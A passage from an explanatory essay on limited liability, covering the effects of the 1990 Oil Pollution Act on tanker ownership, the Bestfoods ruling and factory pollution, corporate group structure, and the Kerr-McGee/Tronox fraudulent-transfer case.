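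The threatened boycott mostly did not happen. A 1992 report for the Department of Energy, cited by Brooks, compared the voyages of 25 of the best-known independent owners in 1989 and 1991 and found virtually no change in their trade with the United States. The United States was the largest market for oil shipping, and the extra cost of serving it was small. Insurance made up 10% to 14% of a tanker's operating costs, so the 18% increase in insurance costs in 1990 raised operating costs by only about 2%. Shell and Elf continued to charter other owners' tankers to US ports, which is consistent with wanting to keep the trade while avoiding the liability.

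Those voyage figures do not rule out that owners divided their fleets, because an owner can put each ship in a new company without changing where it sails. The same report found that companies were still restructuring to limit the assets they put at risk.

### The oil companies' own tankers

Brooks tested the prediction on crude oil moved by water between US ports. If the largest oil companies wanted to pass liability to others, they should have handed more of their oil to independent carriers. The Army Corps of Engineers, which collects monthly reports from ship operators, extracted figures for about 20 of these companies, including their shipping subsidiaries. The table shows the share of the crude they carried and their share of the privately owned US tanker fleet.

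| Year | All domestic crude shipped (million tons) | Carried by the major oil companies (million tons) | Majors' share of crude | Majors' share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 199.2 | 55.5 | 27.9% | 31% |
| 1989 | 181.8 | 52.4 | 28.8% | 31% |
| 1990 | 176.2 | 109.5 | 62.2% | 30% |
| 1992 | 162.8 | 109.1 | 67.0% | 32% |
| 1994 | 144.1 | 97.1 | 67.4% | 38% |
| 1996 | 128.1 | 85.5 | 66.7% | 42% |

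The majors' share of the crude had stayed between 27% and 29% since 1982, but it more than doubled in 1990 and remained high. Pipelines carried about as much crude as before, so a switch between ships and pipelines does not explain the change. Brooks also looked at the United Kingdom, where liability did not change in 1990. Major oil companies there increased their domestic tanker shipments by 12% that year, but the increase had disappeared by 1991. In the United States, the increase for tankers was 114%.

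Some companies gave reasons consistent with Brooks's interpretation. ARCO cited the benefits of control when it announced that it would carry all its own oil. A senior representative of Chevron's shipping business told Brooks that managing its own transport was the best way to reduce the risk of liability.

However, the 1990 jump is suspiciously large. Bush signed the Act on August 18. If the majors had carried 28.8% of the crude until then and all of it afterwards, their share for the whole year would have been only about 55%, so some of the change must have happened before the Act became law. The companies could have been anticipating the Act or reacting to new state laws, but neither explains why their share hardly moved in 1989.

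The majors also owned no more of the fleet in 1990 than before. They might have operated ships that belonged to others, but a change in how the Corps recorded operators would produce the same pattern. As a check, Brooks found that the 20 largest operators of 1990 had carried 38% of the crude in 1989 and 76% in 1990. The check used the same records, so it does not rule out a change in recording.

The fleet figures come from other agencies and show a slower change. Between 1990 and 1996, the majors' share of capacity rose from 30% to 42% because their own capacity fell by about 12% while independent owners' capacity fell by almost half. Brooks considered this consistent with judgment-proof carriers leaving the market, the opposite of what the industry had predicted. But the amount of crude to ship was also falling, and an oil company with less to move has good reason to keep its own ships busy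 and charter fewer from others.

The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found no major changes in the ownership of the domestic tanker fleet between 1990 and 1995. This is more consistent with the independents scrapping ships than with the majors buying them. There is good evidence that the oil companies did not hand their domestic shipping to poorly funded carriers, but weaker evidence that liability caused them to take so much of it back.

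### Why hiring a poor contractor can be expensive

Brooks's explanation is that a judgment-proof contractor is likely to have more accidents, and a court might make the company that hired it pay for them under vicarious liability, which is liability for harm done by someone else.

In Brooks's example, a job earns 100 if there is no accident and nothing if there is one. Whoever does the job can spend 2 on safety and face a 2% chance of an accident, or spend 10 and face a 1% chance. An accident causes 1,000 in harm. The company can pay that in full, but the contractor has only 500.

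If the company does the job itself with low safety spending, it earns 98 on average, spends 2 on safety and expects to pay 20 in damages, which leaves 76. With high safety spending, it earns 99 on average, spends 10 on safety and expects to pay 10 in damages, which leaves 79, so it chooses high spending.

A contractor would pay only about half the damages. If the contractor spent little on safety, it and the company would together make 98 − 2 − 10 = 86, compared with 84 if the contractor were careful. They can share the extra 7 by contracting the job out and skimping on safety.

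Now let *q* be the chance that the company has to pay whatever damages the contractor cannot. The expected bill is 2% of the unpaid 500, multiplied by *q*, which reduces the joint profit to

*86 − 10q.*

Contracting out is worthwhile only if this exceeds 79, which requires *q* to be below 70%. If the accident does 2,000 of harm, the company makes 69 by doing the job itself and the joint profit from contracting out is *86 − 30q*, so the threshold falls to 17/30, or about 57%.

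| | Harm of 1,000 | Harm of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Company does the job itself | 79 | 69 |
| Contractor; company never liable | 86 | 86 |
| Contractor; 40% chance company is liable | 82 | 74 |
| Contractor; 60% chance company is liable | 80 | 68 |
| Contractor; 80% chance company is liable | 78 | 62 |

Once *q* is above 40%, the company wants the contractor to spend more on safety, but it cannot observe what the contractor does. The extra spending would cost the contractor 8 and reduce its expected loss by only 5 (1% of its 500), so the contractor would not choose it. To make the spending worthwhile for the contractor, the company would have to make about 300 of the contractor's pay depend on there being no accident, but the job earns only 100.

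At a 60% chance of liability, doubling the harm makes the company take the work back, as Brooks argues the oil companies did. At 40%, doubling the harm instead increases the advantage of contracting out from 3 to 5. Brooks wrote that higher damages reduce contracting out for any fixed chance of vicarious liability above zero, but his own numbers support this only when the chance is above 50%. The contractor has twice as many accidents as the company would, so a company that pays for fewer than half of them can still save money by contracting out when damages are very large. With a contractor four times as accident-prone, the threshold would be 25%.

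It therefore matters how likely the oil companies were to pay for independent carriers' spills, but Brooks does not estimate this. The federal Act did not make the oil companies liable as cargo owners, though several states' laws did. Courts do not usually make a company pay for an independent contractor's negligence, but they may if the company controlled the work or hired an incompetent contractor. In 1977, a federal appeals court ruled that a contractor too poor to pay damages could count as incompetent, but it abandoned that position in 1993.

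The exception for control can also discourage supervision. In one case against Standard Oil, the court found enough evidence of control for the claim to proceed, largely because the company had given safety manuals to its contractor. A company that wants to avoid liability might therefore decide not to supervise its contractors.

Damage to a company's reputation could matter as much as legal liability. Drivers may blame the brand of petrol they buy for a spill even if the oil company did not own the ship. Exxon's insurers claimed that the company had spent $2 billion after the Valdez accident to protect its image, and disputed whether it had been legally obliged to spend so much. A company that expects to spend heavily after any spill of its oil has good reason to want a careful carrier, even if it is not legally liable for a contractor's spill.

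### Different trades and different owners

Ketkar's figures and Brooks's findings largely concern different companies. Brooks studied oil shipped between US ports, about two-thirds of it from Alaska, in a trade reserved for American ships. Most tankers bringing oil into the country are foreign, and Jin and Kite-Powell report that foreign independent owners carry 70% of US oil imports.

An independent owner may have nothing in the United States except the visiting ship. If a separate company owns that ship, an American court will have difficulty reaching the rest of the fleet. The owner also has no petrol stations for customers to boycott. A major oil company has refineries, pipelines and a well-known name in the country, so it has much more to lose from a contractor's spill. Both findings can therefore be true, because greater liability could have led independent owners to divide their fleets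 and oil companies to distrust those owners.

In the import trade, though, oil companies with similar reasons to fear liability made opposite choices. According to the National Research Council, the amount oil companies brought to the United States in their own ships fell from 74.3 million tons in 1990 to 66.4 million in 1994, while the whole trade grew by about 19%. Exxon went from 10.7 million tons to none, apparently by chartering other companies' ships. Texaco, Shell and BP also cut back sharply, but Chevron, Mobil and Conoco carried more.

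The major oil companies' share of import tonnage fell from about 22.5% to 17%, but the independent owners' share rose only from 75% to 76%. Fleets owned by foreign governments, mainly Saudi Arabia's, gained most of the difference. Oil companies had also been leaving the tanker business worldwide since well before the Act. Industry representatives told the Council that low charter rates and high liability had both encouraged companies to invest elsewhere, and the Council could not establish which mattered more.

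The average age of tankers trading to the United States fell from 11.8 years in 1990 to 10.6 in 1994, while the average for the world fleet rose. Tankers and barges spilled about 12 million gallons in US waters in 1989, but never more than 1.4 million in any year from 1991 to 1996. The National Research Council cautions that one or two accidents could have changed these figures dramatically. Tougher inspections and newer ships would also have reduced spills, so the decline doesn't prove that single-ship companies were careful.

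Even the oil companies that kept control of their tankers did not necessarily expose all their assets to claims from a spill. Brooks notes that many moved their US shipping into separate subsidiaries after the Act, often with names that did not identify the parent company. Exxon Shipping became SeaRiver, and Texaco took its name off 31 tankers. Exxon cited the Act as one reason for the change but denied trying to avoid liability.

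Brooks counted subsidiaries as part of the major oil companies, so he would have counted a company that replaced a contractor with a thinly capitalized subsidiary as having brought shipping back in-house. The parent can supervise a subsidiary's work directly, which it could not do with the contractor in Brooks's example, and the subsidiary may still protect most of the parent's property. But that protection is uncertain. After the Valdez spill, prosecutors argued that Exxon and its shipping subsidiary were one enterprise, and a court held the parent criminally liable because it controlled the subsidiary.

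### When would a limit be better than unlimited liability?

In studying the Act, Jin and Kite-Powell asked whether the law should limit shipowners' liability at all. In their model, foreign owners decide how many tankers to send to the United States, and the government sets a limit, per ton of oil shipped, on what they can owe for spills. A higher limit makes the trade more expensive for owners, so they send fewer tankers.

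If tanker owners compete, unlimited liability is best. The price of shipping then equals the cost of the voyage plus the expected damage from spills and a premium for risk. Because the price includes the damage, the country imports less oil and suffers fewer spills. A limit on liability would leave some of the damage out of the price and encourage too many shipments.

If the owners act as a monopoly, they already hold back tankers to raise prices, and liability drives more of them away. A finite limit may then be best. The government should raise it until

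*benefit lost from fewer shipments = extra damages the owners pay + reduction in the public's cost of bearing risk.*

Jin and Kite-Powell calculated that the best liability limit would be $0.38 per ton of oil shipped if spills cost an average of $0.85 per ton, and $0.93 if they cost an average of $2. They stress that these figures only illustrate the method.

For comparison with the Act, the $0.38 is equivalent to about $17,800 per ton of oil spilled, or 45% of the average damage. The federal limit depends on the size of the ship, not the size of the spill. It would have come to only about $3,600 per ton spilled for the Exxon Valdez, but it would be $300,000 per ton for a 300-ton spill from a large tanker, far more than the likely damage. The federal limit therefore protects owners only in disasters, which is also when a single-ship company is most likely to run out of money.

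The monopoly model favors liability partly because foreign tanker owners pay the damages. If Americans owned the tankers and had monopoly power, the best policy would probably be no liability, because damages would only move money from one group of Americans to another. Jin and Kite-Powell thought the real market was closer to the competitive case, since neither tanker supply nor imports fell much after the Act. On that view, unlimited liability was the right policy.

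But the model leaves out the two factors that matter most for a judgment-proof owner, its inability to pay everything the law requires and its choice of how much care to take. The model treats care as fixed because the Act already required double hulls, so liability can reduce spills in the model only by reducing shipments. In practice, removing the $90 million cap on liability would make no difference to an uninsured company whose only asset is a $40 million tanker.

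### Proof of funds

The Act tries to ensure that owners can pay by imposing a financial responsibility requirement, a rule that a firm must show assets, insurance or a bond before it may operate. A tanker needs a certificate of financial responsibility to trade in US waters, and its operator must show that it could pay the full federal liability limit for the ship.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *NPFC Forms, Publications & Regulations* sets out the main kinds of proof. An insurer can guarantee payment, or a financial company can provide a surety bond, which is a promise to pay if the operator does not. An operator with enough working capital and net worth can rely on its own money. A single-ship company can still operate, but it usually needs a wealthier company to guarantee payment.

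Most tankers get their insurance from P&I clubs, which are mutual associations of shipowners. The clubs objected strongly to the new rules. Price explains that whoever guarantees a certificate must pay the federally required amount regardless of the insurance policy's terms. For example, the guarantor could still have to pay for a spill at a port the policy doesn't cover. The clubs said that owners who used their policies as proof of funds would lose their cover.

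The dispute helped to delay the new certificates. Tankers did not need them until December 1994. Until then, the single-ship companies in Ketkar's 1991 figures faced potentially unlimited claims but had shown only that they could pay about $150 per ton. Other vessels could wait until their existing certificates expired. According to Brooks, some shipowners exploited this by changing a ship's operator, which let them apply for three more years under the old rules. The Coast Guard received 615 new applications in December 1994, compared with about 124 in a normal month.

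Certificates could also make owners more careful. The P&I clubs set premiums partly according to an owner's reputation and the type and age of the ship. If a guarantor likewise charges more for a badly run tanker, its owner has a reason to run it better, even if a spill would bankrupt the company. Texas's rules on bonds for oil wells are a more direct test of this idea.

The certificate covers only the federal limit, which is about $90 million for a tanker able to carry 150,000 tons. If the owner had only the guarantee and a $40 million ship, a $1 billion spill in a state with unlimited liability could leave the state and other victims with more than $800 million that they couldn't collect. Some states with unlimited liability require no more proof of ability to pay than the federal government does. But California requires a tanker owner or operator to show that it can pay at least $1 billion,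 according to West P&I's *Trading to US COFR*.

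## Factory pollution after a 1998 ruling protected parent companies

An oil company that moved its tankers into a subsidiary could not be sure that a court would respect the separation. Parent companies of factories faced similar uncertainty over polluted land until June 1998, when the US Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* made it harder to make a parent pay to clean up its subsidiary's site. The ruling changed the law in only some parts of the country, because courts elsewhere already protected parents. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses this difference to study whether factories polluted more once their parents were less likely to be held liable.

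### Who pays for a polluted site

The Superfund law makes the owner or operator of a polluting site pay for its clean-up, even if the site closed years ago. The average clean-up costs $43 million, which is enough to bankrupt many subsidiaries. The law does not define when a parent company counts as an operator of its subsidiary's plant.

The Bestfoods case concerned a chemical plant in Muskegon, Michigan. CPC International, a food company that later took the name Bestfoods, set up a subsidiary to buy the plant in 1965 and sold it in 1972. The next owner went bankrupt. State inspectors then found thousands of leaking drums of waste, some exploding, and the EPA drew up a clean-up plan that would cost tens of millions of dollars. The federal government sued CPC and several other companies in 1989.

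The trial court held CPC liable because CPC had chosen the subsidiary's directors and filled senior posts with its own officials, and a CPC employee had helped to shape the subsidiary's environmental policy. The regional appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, reversed. The eleven regional appeals courts, each covering several states, had adopted three different tests for parent liability. The last column of the table gives the share of Akey and Appel's data that comes from plants under each test.

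| Test | When a parent was liable as an operator | Appeals courts | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to control | It had the power to control the subsidiary's activities | Fourth, Eighth, Ninth | 28.5% |
| Actual control | The subsidiary did not act independently, for example because the parent took part in its daily operations | First, Second, Third, Eleventh | 22% |
| Veil piercing | Only if a court could pierce the corporate veil | Fifth, Sixth, Seventh, Tenth | 49.5% |

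The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the first two tests. Under *United States v. Bestfoods et al* (1998), a parent can be liable in two ways. A court may pierce the corporate veil and make the parent pay the subsidiary's debt, or it may find that the parent operated the plant itself and is liable for its own conduct.

### Piercing the veil

A court will usually pierce the veil only if it finds that the owners misused the company, for instance to commit fraud, or failed to keep its affairs separate from their own, though the details vary by state. The Sixth Circuit found that CPC and its subsidiary had kept separate identities, and that CPC had not used the subsidiary to commit fraud or injustice.

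Victims often argue that a parent gave its subsidiary too little money. Akey and Appel cite the legal scholars Macey and Mitts, who concluded that this is rarely, if ever, enough on its own to pierce the veil. A parent that keeps proper records and separate accounts can therefore have some confidence that a court will treat even an underfunded subsidiary as a separate company.

American courts apply the same general framework whether a company's owner is a person or another company. In a chapter summarized by the Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2016), Hansmann and the legal scholar Richard Squire argue that courts should instead treat divisions within a corporate group differently from the division between a company and its outside investors. They also think courts should be more willing to disregard a division within a group if the group has already given guarantees to selected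 creditors, such as a bank.

### Operating the plant

A parent can be liable as an operator even if it has not misused the corporate form. The Supreme Court's test concerns the parent's relationship with the plant, not with the subsidiary. To count as an operator, a parent must manage or direct work specifically related to pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about complying with environmental rules. Choosing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budget and setting general policies are normal for a parent and do not make it an operator.

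Cannon and Michaels (2003), in *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript*, describe three situations in which the Court thought a parent might be liable:

- The parent runs the plant in place of the subsidiary, or alongside it in a joint venture.
- A person with posts at both companies departs so far from normal practice that they are really acting for the parent.
- An employee of the parent who has no post at the subsidiary manages or directs the plant's activities.

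Later decisions gave parents considerable freedom. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge considered the conduct of CPC's environmental director, who had advised the subsidiary to delay spending on pollution control and not to tell regulators about an expensive treatment option. The subsidiary followed neither piece of advice, and the director had never visited the plant. The judge regarded the director's conduct as ordinary supervision by a parent company. Akey and Appel's appendix says that the parent was eventually held liable, but Honigman's *Federal Court Holds Parent Corporation Not Liable At Ott-Story Site* reports that the trial court ruled in its favour.

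In *Schiavone v. Pearce*, the court did not hold a parent liable as an operator, although it had supplied the money to buy a contaminated creosote plant and controlled the plant's capital spending, including decisions about physical improvements. Kayser-Roth, a parent that was held liable, had been more directly involved, because one of its officers, who had no post at the subsidiary, had decided to use the chemical that caused the contamination.

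A parent can therefore refuse to pay for cleaner equipment with little risk of becoming an operator. It takes on more risk if it sends its own engineers to manage the waste.

### What the ruling changed for a parent

Suppose a subsidiary has $10 million in assets, and its plant might one day need a $43 million clean-up. Equipment that costs $1 million would lower the chance of needing the clean-up by five percentage points.

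If the parent must pay whatever the subsidiary cannot, the equipment saves the group $2.15 million in expected costs, so it is worth buying. If the parent can lose only the subsidiary, the equipment saves $500,000 and is not worth buying. A subsidiary with $100 million could pay for the whole clean-up itself, so the saving would be $2.15 million under either rule. The ruling should therefore have affected pollution control most at subsidiaries with little money.

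Akey and Appel tested this with the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release into the ground, air and water. Their data run from 1994 to 2003 and cover 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each. They focused on releases into the ground, such as waste in landfills, because these are the main target of Superfund claims.

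They compared plants in the regions that had used the two broader tests with plants in the regions that had always required veil piercing. In simplified form, their main equation is

*log(1 + pounds released) = β × Bestfoods + plant effect + parent-year effect + chemical-year effect + error.*

*Bestfoods* equals one from 1999 on for plants whose parents gained protection, and zero otherwise. The plant effect removes lasting differences between plants. The parent-year effect removes anything that affected all of a parent's plants in a given year, such as a fall in profits, and the chemical-year effect removes national changes in the use of a chemical. *β* is then the extra change in ground releases at plants whose parents gained protection.

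Depending on the controls, *β* was between 0.047 and 0.086, which Akey and Appel report as a rise of 5% to 9% in toxic ground emissions. Several checks support the link with the ruling:

- Plants with no parent company showed no increase, although they were in the same regions. A change in the local economy or in attitudes to pollution should have affected them too.
- Releases into air and water did not clearly change.
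- The two groups of plants had followed similar trends before 1998.
- The increase remained when Akey and Appel left out any one of the eleven regions.

Akey and Appel checked whether companies with plants in both kinds of region had simply moved dirty work to where they had gained protection. They added up each parent's releases of a chemical across all its plants and found an increase of similar size. When they also combined plants in the same industry that released different chemicals, the estimate fell to between 3% and 4%. They attribute the fall to this method counting many unaffected plants as affected.

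### How reliable is the 5% to 9% figure?

About 88% of the records show no ground release. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* (Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw, 2022) shows that this common practice produces estimates that have no natural interpretation and can have the wrong sign.

The method gives small releases a lot of weight. Going from zero to 100 pounds raises a plant's logarithmic measure by 4.6, while going from 1 million to 1.1 million pounds raises it by less than 0.1, even though the second increase is a thousand times larger.

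Cohn and colleagues re-estimated the simplest version of the comparison on Akey and Appel's own data using Poisson regression, which models the expected number of pounds directly and can handle zeros. The logarithmic method gave an increase of 0.047, as before, but the Poisson method gave a decrease of 0.050 with a standard error of 0.138. The 95% confidence interval for the Poisson estimate runs from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 25%. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise in pollution, but the 5% to 9% figure is not a reliable measure of how much extra waste went into the ground.

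Some of Akey and Appel's other results do not depend on logarithms, including their estimates of the probability that a plant released any of a chemical into the ground. At plants with publicly traded parents, this probability rose by about three percentage points, from a typical level of around 16%. For all plants together it rose by only 0.8 points, and that estimate was not statistically significant once Akey and Appel allowed for changes within each industry.

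The results on pollution control also avoid the problem, because they measure only whether a plant took a given kind of action. Plants must tell the EPA what they did to reduce waste at its source. Akey and Appel distinguished changes to the production process, such as better equipment, from changes to operating practices, such as record-keeping and maintenance schedules. After the ruling, production process changes became about 0.8 percentage points less common at the affected plants, a fall of 15% to 17%. The rate of changes to operating practices stayed the same.

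One would expect this if parents were cutting capital spending, although the data count actions, not dollars spent. In 1997, the affected plants reported process improvements for 7.7% of their chemicals, compared with 6.1% at other plants. The fall after the ruling was about half that gap. Parents who expected to pay for clean-ups may have been investing more to avoid them.

Production and employment at the affected plants did not clearly change, so higher output does not seem to explain the extra pollution. Akey and Appel suggest that production and employment did not clearly change because much of the cost of preventing and cleaning up ground pollution is fixed. A new waste system costs about the same whether the factory makes slightly more or less, so a company that doesn't buy one has no particular reason to expand.

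The evidence that parents became less careful is thus stronger than the evidence for any particular increase in pollution. But it depends on a legal difference among only eleven courts, so there are fewer independent comparisons than the half a million plant records might suggest. The EPA may also have pursued nearly insolvent subsidiaries less often after the ruling because it expected to recover less money. If so, some plants could have been responding to weaker enforcement as well as to their parents' new protection.

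### Which plants responded most

Akey and Appel measured each plant's financial strength with a credit score based on how promptly it paid its suppliers. Among plants with below-median scores, process improvements fell by 1.7 percentage points, and the logarithmic measure of ground releases rose by nearly 0.09. Plants with better scores showed no worsening in pollution control or releases. This matches the earlier example, in which the parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary cannot pay.

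Process improvements fell by three percentage points at plants whose parents were closer to financial distress, while the fall at plants with financially healthier parents was smaller and not statistically significant. Akey and Appel advise caution in interpreting these comparisons because the plants in the two groups also differed in other ways.

The financially weak companies that Gormley and Matsa studied had reduced their risks instead, perhaps to protect their managers' jobs. Managers may have had less to fear after Bestfoods, because a parent could more easily survive the failure of a polluting subsidiary. The fall in process improvements was concentrated at companies where executives' pay rose more with share-price volatility, which gave those executives more reason to accept risk.

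Of the two broader tests, only the actual-control test gave a parent a reason to stay out of its subsidiary's affairs, much as Standard Oil might have avoided giving safety manuals to its contractors. Bestfoods let parents under that test supervise more closely, which could have made plants safer. If better supervision had offset much of the harm, the increase in ground releases should have been clearly smaller in the actual-control regions. It was 0.077 there and 0.093 in the ability-to-control regions, a difference well within the margin of error.

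### A test of conduct, not of corporate structure

This is the cleanest test so far of how liability protection affects conduct within an existing corporate group. Tanker owners faced new safety rules and new liability at the same time, and could respond by selling ships or leaving the trade. In Akey and Appel's study, the courts changed the parents' exposure to liability while the factories and their owners stayed largely the same. Many of the comparisons were between plants with the same parent.

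For the same reason, the study cannot show that companies create subsidiaries to escape liability. The parents owned these plants before the ruling, perhaps because they had bought another company or wanted to borrow more cheaply. Akey and Appel did not measure whether parents set up more subsidiaries afterwards or moved dangerous plants into them. The EPA data identify each plant's ultimate parent, but not the number of companies between the two.

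One result suggests parents changed how they funded their subsidiaries. The share of plants with high-risk credit scores rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Parents may have left less money in their subsidiaries once a subsidiary's insolvency became less costly to the parent. But a plant's score could also worsen because environmental penalties made it pay suppliers late, and Akey and Appel found no clear increase in the number of subsidiaries that closed.

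Investors seem to have expected parent companies to benefit. Over the five to ten trading days after the Supreme Court heard arguments in March 1998, shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 0.8% to 1.5% more than those of other parents. There was no similar difference when the Court announced its decision, perhaps because investors had already inferred the likely outcome from the arguments. Even if the gain was real, it would show only that protection was valuable to companies that already had subsidiaries, not that they had created the subsidiaries to obtain it.

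### Where companies put their dirtiest plants

Juyoung Lee and Pratima Bansal studied the layers of companies between a plant and its ultimate parent. According to a 2024 summary by the Strategic Management Society, they examined 7,400 US business sites belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups. Only 6% of the sites did pollution-intensive work, and these tended to be many layers below the parent. Each additional layer was associated with 39% more toxic emissions.

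This correlation shows where in a group pollution occurs, which helps a regulator judge whether the company responsible is likely to be many layers away from the group's money. It does not show that adding a layer makes a plant pollute more. If a group buys a chemical manufacturer and keeps it as a subsidiary, the manufacturer's plants may end up several layers down while polluting exactly as much as before. The group's offices, which pollute very little, are more likely to be near the top. In that case, removing a layer might not change emissions.

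Lee and Bansal's 39% figure is not comparable with Akey and Appel's 5% to 9%. Akey and Appel estimated a change at the same plants over time, whereas Lee and Bansal's figure could reflect both how a group runs its plants and where it places them.

Lee and Bansal looked for signs of a deliberate choice by comparing parents based in states with strict and weak environmental standards. The probability that a site was highly polluting rose with each step down the corporate hierarchy if the parent was in a strict state, but was almost the same at every level if the parent was in a state with weak standards. Acquisitions alone would not obviously produce this pattern, since companies in both kinds of state buy other businesses. Lee and Bansal treated the pattern as evidence of strategic buffering, but accepted that it did not prove companies were using subsidiaries to avoid penalties.

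The pattern could also have causes other than liability for clean-up costs. The government usually brings Superfund claims where the plant is, so strict standards in the parent's home state do not directly increase what the parent owes for a plant elsewhere. A parent in a strict state might care more about its reputation with local regulators and customers. It might also build its dirtiest plants in other states and set up local subsidiaries to run them.

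### Do companies divide themselves more where the law protects them?

Comparisons between countries address corporate structure more directly. In *Towards a Legal Theory of the Firm*, Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi measured how readily courts in sixteen countries treat a group of affiliated companies as one defendant, an approach called enterprise liability. German law tends to regard a subsidiary as an integral part of its group, while British law gives more weight to the legal separation. *Enterprise Liability and the Organization of Production Across Countries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) places the United States between them.

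Groups divided their assets more finely among subsidiaries where enterprise liability was weaker. This is what one would expect if companies choose their structure partly for legal protection, which neither Akey and Appel nor Lee and Bansal could test directly. But the comparison covers only sixteen countries, which also differ in their tax systems, banks and patterns of family ownership. Any of these could affect how many subsidiaries a group has.

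The finding also covers corporate groups in general, not only those in hazardous industries, so many groups may have divided themselves to limit their liability to lenders and suppliers rather than to accident victims. Groups in countries with weaker enterprise liability also grew faster and gave their subsidiaries more autonomy. Belenzon and colleagues attribute these results to groups being able to contain risk. A parent can let a subsidiary's managers try something new if their failure will not bring down the rest of the group. Stronger enterprise liability could therefore discourage some useful ventures as well as dangerous ones, although the study does not measure how many of either.

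## Kerr-McGee and the talc cases: separating liabilities after the harm

A company can also divide itself after it has caused harm, by moving its valuable businesses away and leaving the old claims behind. The oil company Kerr-McGee did this between 2002 and 2006, but its plan failed in court because it left too little money to pay the claims. Johnson & Johnson tried a different version in 2021 with claims over its baby powder. Its first attempt failed because it had promised so much money to pay them.

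### What counts as a fraudulent transfer

When a court undoes a fraudulent transfer, it can order the recipient to return the property or pay its value. Creditors can win by proving that the debtor meant to hinder, delay or defraud them. They can also win without proving intent if the debtor received less than reasonably equivalent value and the transfer left it insolvent or with too little capital for its business.

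Suppose a manufacturer with $10 billion in assets owes $1 billion for a toxic leak. It moves $9.9 billion of property into a new company and gives the new company's shares to its own shareholders. The manufacturer received nothing in return and can no longer pay, so the transfer is fraudulent even if the directors had honest commercial reasons for it. If the manufacturer had instead sold the property for $9.9 billion and kept the cash, the victims would have had no grounds to challenge the sale.

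### How Kerr-McGee left its liabilities behind

Kerr-McGee began as an oil exploration company in 1929. It later mined uranium on Navajo land, treated wood with creosote, a possible carcinogen, and made chemicals for rocket fuel. The bankruptcy judge Allan Gropper (2013) wrote in *In re Tronox Incorporated* that by 2005 the company had only two businesses left. Oil and gas earned an operating profit of about $1.8 billion that year, and titanium dioxide, a white pigment, earned $106 million. Kerr-McGee still had more than 2,700 environmental sites in 47 states. It was spending over $160 million a year on clean-up and faced 9,450 creosote claims.

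These liabilities made Kerr-McGee hard to sell. Anadarko, another oil company, considered buying it in 2002 but decided that its environmental costs would run to billions of dollars, with "no end in sight for at least 30 more years." Kerr-McGee's investment bank, Lehman Brothers, had already advised that a spin-off could isolate the oil business from the old claims. The separation took several steps:

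1. In 2002, Kerr-McGee moved its oil and gas subsidiaries out of the old company and into a new holding company. The old company kept the pigment business and the liabilities of every business the group had closed over some 70 years.
2. In 2005, the two sides signed contracts making the old company, soon to become Tronox, solely responsible for those liabilities. They backdated the contracts to the end of 2002.
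3. In November 2005, Tronox borrowed money and sold shares to the public. It passed $761.8 million of the proceeds to Kerr-McGee and started its independent life with $40 million in cash.
4. In March 2006, Kerr-McGee distributed its remaining Tronox shares to its own shareholders. A few months later, Anadarko bought Kerr-McGee for $18 billion.

The old company had issued about $2 billion of bonds, and its contracts with the bondholders barred it from giving away substantial assets unless the recipient took over the bonds. Kerr-McGee therefore made sure that the bonds moved with the oil business. People living near a creosote plant had no contract with Kerr-McGee, so their claims stayed with the pigment business. Outsiders also had little warning, because Kerr-McGee's public accounts combined the whole group and mentioned the 2002 transfer only briefly.

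Kerr-McGee had a respectable commercial argument for separating the businesses. It thought its share price was too low because analysts who followed oil companies did not know how to value a chemical business. Gropper accepted that such reasons could be sound, but they do not explain why a pigment maker should pay for old uranium mines. Tronox even took on liabilities from Kerr-McGee's former oil drilling and refining businesses, along with $442 million of pension obligations.

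The chemical company Ineos indicated that it would pay $1.2 billion for Kerr-McGee's pigment business without the old liabilities but only $300 million with them. Kerr-McGee insisted that any buyer accept all the liabilities, and several bidders withdrew.

### Tronox's bankruptcy and the $5.15 billion settlement

Tronox struggled almost immediately. It could afford only about $90 million a year for the old liabilities, much less than Kerr-McGee had been spending, and the head of its clean-up division admitted to postponing work. Those payments still took 56% of Tronox's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization in 2006, and 95% in 2007. Kerr-McGee had agreed to reimburse up to $100 million of clean-up costs, but only after Tronox spent more at each site than it could afford. By March 2009 Tronox had received less than $5 million.

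Tronox filed for bankruptcy in January 2009. The timing helped Kerr-McGee's defence, since the financial crisis was at its worst and demand for white pigment depended on American house-building. Kerr-McGee argued that the pigment business had been worth more than $1 billion when it became independent. It pointed to a late bid of $1.3 billion from the investment firm Apollo. But Apollo also wanted Kerr-McGee to cover up to $500 million of possible losses, and the two had not agreed on terms. Kerr-McGee had also told the bondholders' representatives that the old company had given up substantially all its assets, which contradicted its defence.

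Gropper ruled against Kerr-McGee on both grounds in December 2013, finding that it had intended to hinder and delay creditors and that the transfer had left Tronox insolvent and undercapitalized without giving it reasonably equivalent value. The evidence of intent was unusually good. On 96 days, beginning in early 2005, Kerr-McGee's lawyers researched fraudulent-transfer cases over other failed spin-offs. When Lehman drafted a presentation that called the separation "Complicated under bankruptcy scenario," Kerr-McGee's chief financial officer had Lehman delete the phrase before the board saw it.

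Gropper put the damages between $5.1 billion and $14.1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bankruptcy Court Awards Between $5.1 Billion And $14.1 Billion* (2013). Anadarko and its Kerr-McGee subsidiaries settled in April 2014 for $5.15 billion, near the bottom of that range. The department's *United States Announces $5.15 Billion Settlement of Litigation Against Subsidiaries of Anadarko* says about $4.4 billion would pay for clean-up and other environmental claims, including roughly $985 million for some 50 abandoned uranium mines in and around the Navajo Nation. The settlement took effect in January 2015, according to the EPA's *Settlement Documents*.

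The recovery was large, but slow and risky. Tronox's commercial creditors took shares in the reorganized company, and its bankruptcy plan projected that they would recover at least 58% of what they were owed. The governments and injured people agreed to take some cash and whatever the lawsuit produced, which they received almost six years after it began. The trial alone took 34 days, with 28 witnesses and more than 6,100 exhibits. The federal government helped to bring the case, which a few hundred sick neighbours of a single plant probably could not have afforded to do.

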